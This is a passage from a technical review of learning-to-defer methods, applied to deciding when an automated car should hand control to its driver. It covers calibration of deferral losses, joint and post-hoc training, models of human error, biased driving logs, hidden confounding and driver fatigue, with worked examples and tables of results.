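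Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, showed that the softmax itself was not to blame. They proved that the fault affects every loss of this type that treats "defer" as interchangeable with the other outputs. "Brake" and "continue" are rivals, since only one can be right, but the driver's being right does not compete with either. Their asymmetric softmax therefore computes the answers' probabilities from the answers' scores alone, and estimates the driver's accuracy as

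$$\frac{e^{g_\perp}}{e^{g_\perp} + \sum_k e^{g_k} - \max_k e^{g_k}}$$

This can never exceed 1. Leaving out the largest answer's term also means the estimate exceeds the best answer's probability only when "defer" has the highest score, so the probabilities always agree with the decision. The table compares the methods using scores of 1 for "brake", 0 for "continue" and 2 for "defer".

| Method | Brake is right | Continue is right | Driver is right |
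|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.99 |
| One-vs-all | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

One-vs-all and the asymmetric softmax agree about the driver here only because "continue" happens to have a score of 0.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods using both simulated and real human answers. The simulated person classified photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and was right 75 per cent of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the other 40. The real answers were recorded from people classifying distorted photographs from a set called ImageNet-16H. Coverage is the share of cases that the machine handles without deferring to the person.

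| Person | Method | Error (%) | Coverage (%) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Original softmax | 24.1 | 60.3 | 18.7 |
| Simulated | One-vs-all | 22.8 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| Simulated | Asymmetric softmax | 22.5 | 92.6 | 5.6 |
| Recorded | Original softmax | 15.1 | 26.4 | 22.9 |
| Recorded | One-vs-all | 14.2 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Recorded | Asymmetric softmax | 12.6 | 39.5 | 8.1 |

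The original softmax called on the simulated person in about 40 per cent of cases. The asymmetric softmax did so in about 7 per cent and made slightly fewer mistakes. Needless calls did no harm in this test on photographs, but in a car each one would hand control to the person unnecessarily.

Even the smallest calibration gap in the table is far too large for driving. In the earlier motorway example, the machine's and the person's error rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points. An estimate that is typically off by 5 points cannot show which of them is better.

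### Training together or adding the rule afterwards

These losses train the machine and the deferral rule together. A manufacturer with a finished driving system may want to keep it unchanged and only add a rule for when to hand over control.

Joint training can help when the machine is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of cases, one of which the person handled well, and a machine that could draw only one straight boundary. A machine trained alone has to fit both groups and may do badly on both, whereas a jointly trained machine can focus on the group that the person finds hard. Over 200 trials, the jointly trained system was right 6.4 percentage points more often on average than one trained separately. This gain required a setting that stops the machine from learning the right answer on any example the person got right, which gives up the guarantee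 of consistency. The consistent version of joint training only matched separate training.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how much separate training can lose. They measured the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Let $d_M$ be the dimension of the machine's family and $d_R$ that of the deferral rule's. For problems with two answers and the best choice of families with those dimensions, the extra error in the worst case lies between

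$$\frac{1}{d_M+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d_R}{d_M}$$

If $d_M$ is 1,000 and $d_R$ is 10, separate training trails joint training by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point in the worst case. A large driving network therefore probably has less to gain from joint training than a small one. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a simulated person, the gap shrank as the machine's network grew.

Separate training can also make better use of the data, because the machine can learn from every example with a known right answer, and only the rule needs examples that include the person's answer. Charusaie and colleagues found that separate training did better when few of the CIFAR-10 images came with the person's answer. They also proved that choosing which cases to ask the person about can greatly reduce the number of answers needed, if some model in the chosen family can predict the person's mistakes perfectly.

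Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to train with little human data. They used 5,000 photographs to train a model that predicts when a person errs, filled in the missing human results for another 50,000 with its predictions, and then trained the machine and the deferral rule together. They drew the human answers at random from labels that crowdworkers had given the same photographs, and these answers were right 95.2 per cent of the time. The combined system was right 96.3 per cent of the time. The approach of Raghu and colleagues reached 95.1 per cent, no better than sending every photograph to a person.

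Adding a deferral rule to a machine that is already trained is a simpler problem. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, with one person and errors that all count equally, the problem reduces to ordinary yes-or-no classification. If the person and the machine are both right or both wrong, it makes no difference who acts, so the rule only has to learn from the cases where exactly one of them is right and predict which one.

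Driving may provide few cases where only one of the two, the machine or the driver, is right. Suppose that in 10,000 recorded moments both are right 9,700 times and both are wrong 50 times. That leaves only 250 examples to learn from, and more hours of uneventful motorway driving would add few more.

Researchers are still developing ways to add a deferral rule after the machine has been trained. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) reweight the data towards cases where the machine does well, and separately towards cases where the person does well. They train a score to estimate the ratio between the two weightings, and the system defers depending on whether the score passes a threshold. Depending on how the reweighting is defined, the result is either Chow's rule or a rule that takes the person's performance into account.

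Joint training has a further disadvantage in a car, because a machine that has learned to leave roadworks to the driver may handle them very badly, yet it has to keep steering through them until the driver is ready. The asymmetric softmax offers some protection. Cao and colleagues proved that if its loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the pair's error rate and the error rate the machine would have if it handled every case alone are each within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of their own minimum. But the bound is loose, since it can guarantee less than 1 percentage point of extra error only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.00005.

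Joint training also fits the machine to a particular person's weaknesses, so if the driver is replaced or changes over time, the whole driving system might need retraining and retesting instead of just the rule. Adding the rule afterwards seems better for a large system that has already passed its safety tests, when there are few records of human mistakes. Joint training makes more sense for a small model with plenty of human answers to learn from.

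### Underfitting and the case against the extra output

Adding a penalty for deferral can make the machine itself worse by causing it to underfit, meaning that it fails to learn patterns in its training data. Earlier researchers traced this problem to the way the penalty enters the loss, according to *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

In Mozannar and Sontag's general loss, each output gets a weight equal to the highest cost of any output minus its own cost. If the penalty for deferring is 0.1 and the driver was wrong, deferring costs 1.1, a wrong answer costs 1 and the right answer costs 0. The right answer therefore gets a weight of 1.1 and each wrong answer gets 0.1. The weight on wrong answers does little harm when the only choices are "brake" and "continue". But with 100 possible manoeuvres, the 99 wrong ones have a combined weight of 9.9, and training pushes the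 network to spread its shares thinly across them. Liu and colleagues describe remedies that either correct for the penalty after training or remove the unwanted weights during it.

Liu and colleagues found that underfitting can also occur without a penalty if the machine has several people to choose from, as it might in a fleet with remote operators. The usual design gives each operator an output, and every operator who was right adds another term to the loss. In the earlier example, "brake" is right 60 per cent of the time and a person is right 80 per cent of the time. With one operator, the ideal shares of "brake" and "continue" are 0.33 and 0.22. With ten such operators they shrink to 0.07 and 0.04, which makes it harder for the network to learn which action is better. When the researchers added simulated specialists in dog breeds to an image classifier, the whole system became less accurate,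 even though each specialist brought new knowledge. Their solution, PiCCE, counts only the correct expert with the highest score in each example.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, argue that the extra-output design is flawed because it makes answers and people compete with one another, although several people can be right at once. They also criticise PiCCE for lowering the score of every correct expert except the favourite, so the system may never learn to use a specialist who is only occasionally needed. Their "decoupled" loss uses an ordinary softmax for the machine's answers and a separate yes-or-no output for each person. In the braking example, with equal weight on both parts, this loss is 0.63 if the driver was right and 1.63 if the driver was wrong.

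They tested the losses on CIFAR-10 with groups of simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. The table gives the share of images each system got right.

| Method | 8 experts (%) | 32 experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Machine alone | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Original softmax | 81.5 | 71.2 |

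Every method except the decoupled loss did worse than the machine would have without experts. The differences were much smaller with recorded human answers. With five people per image, the decoupled loss reached 96.2 per cent and the original softmax 95.6 per cent.

Much of this criticism matters little for a car with one driver, because the distortion grows with the number of people who are right, and a single driver can at most double the weight of an example. In the braking example, the push on "continue" roughly doubles, from −0.16 to −0.31, when the driver was right. The calibration fault is more serious because it occurs even with one person.

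Montreuil and colleagues also tested joint training on pictures of clothing, again with simulated experts. When the machine and the deferral rule were separate networks, training them together rather than one after the other changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Letting them share part of a network raised accuracy from about 95.5 to 95.9 per cent. This gain is small, and getting it would mean retraining a finished driving system.

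### Steering angles and other continuous outputs

Whether to brake or continue is a choice from a list, but a steering angle can take any value within a range, so there is no list of scores to which a designer could add "defer". The angle also doesn't show how confident the machine is, since the machine may be just as certain about a sharp turn as a gentle one.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, train a separate deferral score $u(x)$ instead. The machine steers if the score is positive, and otherwise the person does. If $\ell_M$ and $\ell_H$ are the machine's and the human's losses on an example, training minimises

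$$\ell_H\,\Phi(u(x)) + \ell_M\,\Phi(-u(x))$$

where $\Phi$ is a decreasing function such as $\Phi(u)=e^{-u}$. A large human loss pushes the score up, towards the machine, and a large machine loss pushes it down.

Suppose the correct steering angle is 5 degrees, the machine chooses 2 and the driver chooses 4. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, so training minimises $e^{-u} + 9e^{u}$. The minimum is at $u = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{9}$, or about −1.1, and because this score is negative, the driver steers. Over many examples with the same sensor readings, the average losses replace 9 and 1, so the sign of the score shows who has the lower expected loss and should steer. Mao and colleagues proved that the method is consistent for training the machine and the deferral rule together when the loss has an upper limit, as it does for steering because the wheels can turn only so far. They proved a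 matching result for a machine that has already been trained, showing that the method finds the best deferral rule for that machine.

Their experiments used a simple linear model as the machine and a small neural network in place of a person. The three standard datasets covered aerofoil noise, house prices and the strength of concrete, rather than driving. The table gives the average squared error.

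| Data | Machine alone | Trained together | Rule added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil | 23.4 | 19.0 | 18.6 |
| Housing | 22.7 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| Concrete | 120.2 | 104.4 | 114.7 |

Deferral reduced the error in every case. Joint training performed better on housing and concrete, but each figure is an average of only three runs, and the housing results varied so much between runs that the difference there could be due to chance.

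Squared error is also an awkward measure for steering because it treats only one angle as correct. If a car can safely pass a fallen branch on either side and the recorded answer is to go right, a driver who goes left is scored as badly wrong. A better loss would measure where the steering takes the car over the next few seconds, which depends on a series of decisions.

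## Estimating where a human driver will err

To decide who should handle a junction, a car has to estimate how likely the driver is to make a mistake there, often before they have driven through it. The human model makes this estimate from how the driver or other people handled similar situations. There are three kinds of human model. A correctness model predicts whether the person will be right, an action model predicts what the person will do, and a difficulty model scores how hard a situation is for people in general.

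### What each kind of model learns

| Model | Training data | Output | Use in the deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The person's answers and the right answers | Probability that the person is right | Compare it with the machine's probability of being right |
| Action | The person's actions, plus the right answers if the rule is to judge those actions | Probability of each action | Work out the expected loss of letting the person act |
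| Difficulty | Several people's answers to the same cases | Score for how much people disagree | Rank cases, or improve an estimate of one person's error |

A correctness model has the least to learn because it predicts only whether the person will be right. When there are 20 possible answers, 19 are wrong, and Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* that predicting which wrong answer the person will pick is unnecessary unless the person regularly confuses particular answers. The drawback in driving is that braking a little late and failing to see a pedestrian both count as "wrong".

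An action model keeps those apart. If it predicts that the driver will brake with probability 0.9 and carry on with probability 0.1, a designer can attach a loss to each action and change the losses later without retraining the model. But the action probabilities alone don't show how often the driver is right. The stationary lorry from earlier has broken down in half of the situations that look the same to the sensors. Suppose drivers overtake in half of these situations and wait in the other half. Drivers who are guessing would be right half the time, while drivers who can see something the sensors miss might be right 90 per cent of the time with the same action probabilities.

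Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, therefore train three models: $p(y\mid x)$ for the right answer, $p(h\mid x)$ for the person's answer $h$, and $p(y\mid x,h)$ for the right answer once the person has spoken. Let $u(\hat y,y)$ be the benefit of answering $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$, and $c$ the cost of asking. Their system consults the person when

$$\sum_h p(h\mid x)\,\max_{\hat y}\sum_y p(y\mid x,h)\,u(\hat y,y)\;-\;c\;>\;\max_{\hat y}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,u(\hat y,y)$$

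If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then in the lorry example the left side is $0.9-c$ and the right side is 0.5, so asking a well-informed driver is worthwhile whenever $c$ is below 0.4.

This formula assumes that the machine makes the final decision, so it is unsafe for a handover. It values a driver who is wrong nine times in ten as highly as one who is right nine times in ten, because the machine could always do the opposite of what the worse driver says. After a handover, nobody reverses the driver's choices. A car should therefore replace the inner maximum with the benefit of the driver's own action, $\sum_y p(y\mid x,h)\,u(h,y)$, which scores the two drivers at 0.1 and 0.9.

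A difficulty model doesn't need the right answers at all. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained one on retina photographs that several doctors had graded, to find the patients who most needed a second opinion. One of their scores is

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$. If eight drivers in ten would take the left lane at the roadworks and two the right, the score is $1-0.64-0.04=0.32$, the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. The score would be the same if the two were right and the eight wrong, and it would be zero if everybody misread the cones in the same way. So it cannot stand in for the driver's chance of error, though it could be a useful input to a correctness model.

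One way to learn such a score is to train a classifier to predict the spread of answers and calculate the score from its output. The other is to predict the score directly. Suppose a worker waves cars left half the time and right half the time, always clearly, but the car's sensors can't make out the gesture. Drivers always agree, so the true score is 0. The classifier can learn only that half of all drivers go left, so this method gives a score of 0.5. The 2018 paper proves that the classifier method has this bias whenever people have information the model lacks, and that direct prediction avoids it. On the retina photographs, the direct model ranked a disputed image above an undisputed one 78.1 per cent of the time. The classifier did so 73.4 per cent of the time, and an improved version 76.6 per cent.

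### Hard for people, hard for machines

If people and machines struggled with the same situations, the machine's own uncertainty would also help predict the driver's errors. In their 2019 study of retina triage, Raghu and colleagues measured human and machine error separately. They defined the human error on each test image as the share of individual doctors whose grade differed from the one a panel of doctors had agreed on after discussion. If two doctors in eight differed from the panel, the error was 25 per cent. For the machine, they calculated how likely its ranking of the images was to put each patient on the wrong side of the threshold for referral to a specialist.

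Calculating those figures requires the panel's verdict, which isn't available for a new patient. The researchers therefore trained two small neural networks to predict the errors from the image alone. One predicted whether the diagnostic algorithm's output would differ from the doctors' grades, and the other predicted whether the doctors would disagree with each other. The second network uses an image's difficulty as a proxy for whether a doctor will grade it correctly, so it can't predict mistakes that all the doctors make. Even so, the two networks produced the larger mistake-free group of images described earlier, though some of that gain may have come from a better estimate of the algorithm's errors.

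Wilder and colleagues found a sharper difference in slides of lymph nodes, which pathologists had checked for breast cancer under realistic time pressure. An expert with unlimited time supplied the right answers. Two visual features were enough to pick out a group containing only 10 per cent of the slides but more than 68 per cent of the human errors, so a pathologist was about 19 times as likely to err on a slide in that group as on one outside it. A machine trained in the ordinary way also did badly there, with an error rate of 29 per cent. When Wilder and colleagues trained the machine jointly with the rule for when to consult a person, it made no errors in that group but more errors elsewhere, including on a group of slides that the pathologists almost never got wrong.

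The dataset had only 127 slides, so the group held about 13, and the overall loss fell by just 2 per cent. In a second test, on 14,000 galaxy images that volunteers had sorted by shape, joint training cut the loss by 39 per cent on average for the simplest models and by about 9 per cent for larger ones, consistent with the earlier finding that it helps small models most. Joint training also made more difference on the cancer slides when a missed tumour counted twice as much as a false alarm.

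A similar mismatch seems likely in driving. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022), a survey of ways to model human decisions, describes how people can miss something in plain sight because something more striking has caught their attention. A driver watching a lorry merge from the left may miss a cyclist on the right whom the car's cameras pick up easily. The driver might easily spot an overturned trailer that the machine misses because its training data contained nothing like it.

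### Learning from a few answers

Most deferral methods need the person's answer to every training example. Nobody can ask a new car owner to sit through 40,000 traffic scenes.

Hemmer and colleagues need only a few answers from the person. They first train a network on all the images and their correct answers, so that it learns which images resemble one another. A small model that uses this network's output then learns from the person's few answers where that person tends to be right. It fills in the missing answers, and any ordinary deferral method can train on the completed set. With 20 classes of photograph and simulated people, six answers per class were enough to reach about 99 per cent of the accuracy that a full set of 40,000 answers gave. With a real radiologist and a yes-or-no question about chest X-rays, twelve answers in total were enough to reach about 99 per cent of the accuracy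 that a full set gave.

The radiologist result may be less impressive than it looks, because the method could have learned how good this radiologist was overall and little about where the mistakes were. One version of the method scored about 92 out of 100 at predicting the radiologist's right and wrong answers, whether it was given eight answers or 500, and with eight the score was the same in all five runs. A model that predicted "right" for every image would also score the same each time.

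Hemmer and colleagues also gave each simulated person strengths in similar subjects, which suited the method. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, simulated people whose mistakes followed no such pattern. With 70 per cent of the answers missing, filling them in gave an average accuracy of about 66 per cent, below the 67.7 per cent from using only the available answers. Their own method, which alternates between estimating the missing answers and training the deferral rule, reached 71.2 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent when none were missing. It also did best on three sets of medical images with real human answers, usually by 1 to 3 points.

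Scarce data are a bigger problem in driving because mistakes are rare. A driver who errs in 2 per cent of decisions at roadworks has only a 22 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in twelve decisions. It would take about 150 decisions without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 2 per cent. For the motorway, it would take about 1,500 to be as confident that the rate was below the 0.2 per cent in the earlier example.

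### Starting from other drivers

A car can begin with what it knows about drivers in general and adjust as it learns about this one. Suppose drivers err in 2 per cent of decisions at unmarked junctions, and the designer gives that figure the weight of 100 decisions. If a new driver makes 3 mistakes in the first 50, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{2+3}{100+50}=3.3\%$$

which lies between the general rate of 2 per cent and the driver's own 6 per cent. After 500 decisions and 30 mistakes, it would be 5.3 per cent, and the general rate would hardly matter.

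*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) does something similar with neural networks, so the estimate can vary by case as well as by person. The method trains on many people and gives the deferral rule a small set of the current person's past answers. One version keeps training the network on those answers. Another summarises them, giving most weight to answers from similar cases. In a car, when a roundabout comes into view, the second version could rely mostly on how the driver handled earlier roundabouts, even if the driver is poor at most other things.

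One test of this rule used photographs of German traffic signs and simulated people, each of whom knew five types of sign perfectly and was less reliable on the rest. The rule was given 50 answers from each person, and half the people in the test were new to it. It chose better cases to defer than a rule built for the average person did, and its advantage was largest when people's abilities differed most. When their abilities were nearly the same, the rule built for the average person was good enough.

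An estimate based on the average person can be badly wrong for an individual. In a toy example, Tailor and colleagues simulated three people, who were right 1, 80 and 95 per cent of the time, and a group of cases on which the machine could only guess. The adaptive rule deferred the whole group to the best person and nothing to the worst, while the rule for the average person treated all three people alike.

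A car must also decide who drives on the first day, before it has any record of the driver. With no past answers, one version of the adaptive rule kept nearly 99 per cent of cases for the machine, which Tailor and colleagues consider safe. But this is safe only if the machine can handle those cases. At roadworks that the machine can't drive through, it would make more sense to assume the driver is average, which they also suggest. They propose that a doctor could do a few warm-up diagnoses before a shift. Similarly, a new owner could drive by hand for a week or answer questions about recorded scenes.

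### What driving logs leave out

An obvious source of data is the logs of cars that already drive themselves part of the time. But drivers don't take over at random, and the logs only record what happened with whoever was driving at each moment. If the machine drove through a junction, nobody knows what the driver would have done there.

The table shows 10,000 invented passes through roadworks. In most of them, the layout is clear and drivers let the machine drive. In a tenth, the layout is confusing and drivers usually take the wheel.

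| Layout | Passes | Human drove | Human errors | Machine drove | Machine errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 8,800 | 264 (3%) |
| Confusing | 1,000 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 9,000 | 304 (3.4%) |

The human errs less often than the machine in both layouts, but more than twice as often overall, because most of the human's passes were the confusing ones. If each had driven every pass, the human's error rate would have been 1.9 per cent and the machine's 4.7 per cent. A car using a human model trained on the totals would therefore keep control when it should hand over. The bias can also favour the human if people mostly take over on roads they know well, because the log will then overstate how well they drive elsewhere.

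The usual correction is to count rare choices more heavily. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, use it to learn from records that show only the result of the action somebody took, such as whether a customer accepted the one price on offer. If $a_i$ is the action in record $i$, $r_i$ its result and $\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$ the probability that people took that action in such a situation, the average result of a new policy $\pi$ is approximately

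$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

In the roadworks example, the action is who drives and the result is whether there was an error. Drivers took over in 1 in 45 of the clear passes, so each of those takeovers counts 45 times. They took over in 80 per cent of the confusing passes, so each of those takeovers counts 1.25 times. The estimated error rate for a human who always drives is $(2\times 45+80\times 1.25)/10{,}000$, or 1.9 per cent, which is correct.

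In the main setting that Gao and colleagues studied, people had made every recorded decision, so the results of those decisions were known. The researchers used the weights to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen differently. Their method uses the same records to learn both the algorithm's policy and the rule for choosing between the algorithm and the person. It depends on three conditions, all of which are doubtful in driving.

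The first assumption is that the log contains everything that affected both the choice and the result. If the sensors don't record whether the layout was confusing, every human pass gets the same weight of 10 and the estimate stays at 8.2 per cent.

The second is overlap, which means that each action had some chance of being taken in every kind of situation. If no driver ever takes over on a clear, dry motorway, the log contains no evidence of how people drive there, and weighting cannot make up for that. When takeovers happen but are rare, a few errors can change the estimate a lot. Four errors in the clear passes instead of two would raise it from 1.9 to 2.8 per cent. Gao and colleagues suggest filling such gaps by assuming that an action people never chose would have turned out badly. That is sensible for a content moderator who always deletes a certain kind of post, but less so for drivers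 who never let the machine handle roundabouts, because they might only be acting out of habit.

The third condition is that an action has the same result regardless of who or what prompted it. Unlike a driver who chose to take over, one who is suddenly asked to may not have noticed the roadworks yet, so errors just after a handover could be more common than in the log.

### When the log omits the driver's reason

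Drivers often act on things that sensors miss, such as a gesture or a report on the radio. Statisticians call such a factor a hidden confounder when it affects both the driver's choice and the outcome. No method can remove its effect from the data alone, but statisticians can calculate how much a confounder of a given strength could bias the estimate.

Let $e(x)$ be the probability of a takeover given what the log records, and $e(x,u)$ the probability given the hidden factor $u$ as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, assume that

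$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\;\le\;\Lambda$$

so that the hidden factor changes the odds of a takeover by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. This limits how much weight each pass could deserve, and so gives a range for each error rate. Here are the ranges for the roadworks log when it doesn't record the layout.

| $\Lambda$ | Human error (%) | Machine error (%) |
|---|---|---|
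| 1 (no hidden factor) | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.5 to 15.6 | 3.2 to 3.7 |
| 36 | 1.0 to 88.5 | 3.0 to 12.8 |
| True values | 1.9 | 4.7 |

The confusing layout raises the odds of a takeover 36-fold, so $\Lambda=2$ allows for too weak a hidden factor. At that setting the ranges don't overlap, and the machine wrongly looks safer. At $\Lambda=36$ the ranges do contain the true values, but they are too wide to show who drives better. The right $\Lambda$ can't be estimated from the log, so somebody has to judge how much drivers know that the sensors don't record.

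Li and colleagues use such ranges to choose between two actions, such as braking and carrying on. The more the ranges overlap, the more likely their system is to defer to a person. The earlier *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) gives a simpler rule for medical treatments, which is to defer whenever the range for the difference between two treatments includes zero. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) also combines deferral with a range of possible probabilities for the recorded actions. According to Li and colleagues, this method optimises for the worst case in that range, and its results can be unstable because a few rare records may get very large weights.

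The reason to defer here is that the person may know the hidden factor. Li and colleagues build this in by assuming that the expert who receives a case also made the recorded decisions and would decide the same way again. That may be close to the truth for a consultant with a steady practice. It is a stronger assumption about a driver who has been watching a film, and it fails when someone else is driving the car. Without it, wide ranges show only that the machine lacks information, and deferring on that basis repeats the mistake of Chow's rule, which doesn't account for how well the person would do.

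### Data for a model of the driver

A useful model of driver error would need data on the road and traffic, such as the type of junction, the state of the lane markings, visibility, speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. It would also need the driver's record in similar places and when they last drove by hand. Tiredness and attention matter too, but they change during a single drive.

Recordings of ordinary manual driving avoid the problem of selective takeovers, because the person drives all the time. One of the largest collections comes from the naturalistic driving study of the second US Strategic Highway Research Program, which fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. Its data could train an action model directly, and also a population model, because the study followed the same people over many trips. The highD dataset, filmed by drones above German motorways,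 records the precise movements of thousands of vehicles, but it follows each one only briefly and doesn't show who was driving or where they were looking. Neither dataset shows how the same people would drive after an hour of automation.

A correctness model also needs a definition of a mistake. Crashes are too rare to learn from, so a researcher would have to count lesser events such as hard braking or drifting out of the lane. But hard braking may be the right response to a child in the road, and counting it as an error would penalise alert drivers. A panel could review the recordings, as the doctors did with the retina photographs, but it would have to watch many hours of uneventful driving to find a few mistakes.

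Driving simulators can show the same hazard to hundreds of people, as a difficulty model requires, and can present rare hazards often. They can also assign control at random, so that the human and the machine each face a fair sample of every situation. On real roads, random assignment would be acceptable only where both are known to be safe, which is where the choice between them matters least. The survey by Fuchs and colleagues points to another kind of model, which simulates a driver's thinking and movements to predict how long they will take to resume control, given what they were doing when control passed to them. This model predicts only the time, so a deferral rule would still need a separate estimate of how well the person drives afterwards.

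## When the driver's reliability changes

A human model trained on past drives estimates how reliable a driver usually is in a given situation. But the same driver may be alert when a journey begins and half asleep an hour later. Let $t$ count the decisions since the start of the drive. The driver's chance of being right, $P(m=y\mid x)$, then becomes $P_t(m_t=y\mid x)$, and the optimal rule is

$$r^*(x,t)=1 \quad\text{when}\quad P_t(m_t=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

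Mou and colleagues derive this the same way as the fixed rule. The right side has no $t$ because they assume the task itself stays the same. Nightfall doesn't break this assumption, since the car's cameras record the darkness as part of $x$.

Suppose the machine is right in 85 per cent of roadworks decisions. The driver is right in 95 per cent of them during the first half of a drive and 70 per cent during the second, or 82.5 per cent on average. A rule based on the driver's average always chooses the machine, so 85 per cent of decisions are right. A rule that follows the change chooses the driver for the first half and the machine for the second, so 90 per cent are right. If the driver's accuracy fell only to 88 per cent, both rules would choose the driver throughout, and following the change would gain nothing.

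Real tiredness may often be too slight to change who should act. For one test, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of a working week from a study of junior radiologists and scaled it to the accuracy of radiologists reading chest X-rays. The changes were too small to alter the deferral decisions, so the researchers multiplied the swings within each day by up to six. Their method did better than the standard one on this exaggerated pattern, which they call a stress test.

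### Learning how a person changes

Mou and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the person's current reliability. The simpler one gives the network a separate "defer" output for each time step. The network can then learn that a person usually becomes less reliable after the 30th case, but it can't detect that this has happened earlier than usual today.

The other method uses a recurrent network, which processes the cases in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. At each step, the network receives the new image and whether the person was right on the last case it deferred. Training uses the softmax loss summed over the sequence and gives the network the person's result at every step. In use, the network gets a new result only when it defers, and it keeps that result until it defers again.

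The proof that this training leads to the optimal rule assumes that the person's past results carry no information about the right answer beyond what is in $x$. That assumption is doubtful on a road, because a driver who misreads one set of cones may be at a badly laid-out site, where the machine is also more likely to go wrong.

For their main test, the researchers needed people whose accuracy changed during a session, and found them in CIFAR-10H, a record of 2,571 crowdworkers who each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 photographs in sequence. Only 18 of these workers became more than 10 percentage points less accurate from the first half of the session to the second. The researchers chose three of the 18, compressed each one's accuracy curve into 50 steps, and simulated a person whose accuracy followed that curve regardless of what the photograph showed. The table gives the share of photographs that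 each system got right.

| How the person's accuracy changed | Standard method (%) | One output per step (%) | Recurrent network (%) | Recurrent network, no results seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a sharp fall | 90.38 | 93.83 | 93.70 | 93.34 |
| A brief collapse, then recovery | 91.51 | 93.52 | 93.66 | 93.62 |
| A gradual decline after a strong start | 93.93 | 94.86 | 94.84 | 94.80 |

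The researchers also replayed the three people's real answers. The recurrent network beat the standard method by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This shows that the method still works when people find some photographs harder than others. However, the answers came from the same sessions as the accuracy curves used for training. A car would have to use earlier drives to predict how reliable the driver will be on a new one, which is harder.

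Access to the person's results made little difference, as the last two columns show. Most of the improvement came from information about the person's usual pattern. Results were more useful when the simulated person departed from that pattern. When the researchers lowered the person's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, access to results added 0.20 to 0.58 points during those steps. The network's lead over the standard method still shrank, from 2.15 to 0.74 points for the second person.

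The recurrent network can also do worse than the standard method, which ignores time. In one test, the session ran ten steps longer than any in training, and the third person's accuracy stayed 10 points below its expected level. The network was 1.58 points less accurate than the standard method. A car could face similar conditions on an unusually long journey.

Late results reduced the benefit more than wrong ones did. For the first person, delivering results only every ten steps cut the benefit from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30 per cent of them at random cut it to 0.27. Results in a car would often be late or missing, because nobody grades the driver's decisions as they happen.

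### When each decision tires the person

In those tests, the person's accuracy follows the clock, regardless of who handles the cases. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make it depend on workload instead. Their method, FALCON, keeps a count $\rho$ of the cases the person has handled. The count rises by one when the system defers and stays the same when the machine acts. After a short warm-up, the person's accuracy falls from a peak towards a floor:

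$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\rho_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{mid}}$ is the count at which half the fall has happened, and $k$ sets how steep the fall is. In one of the paper's example curves, the peak is 1, the floor is 0.7 and $k$ is 0.1. If the midpoint comes at 75 cases, the person is right 98 per cent of the time after 50 cases, 85 per cent after 75 and 72 per cent after 100.

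Each deferral now affects later ones. Giving a rested person an easy case might slightly improve the result on that case, but leave them more tired for a hard one. Comparing the person's and the machine's chances of error one case at a time is therefore no longer optimal.

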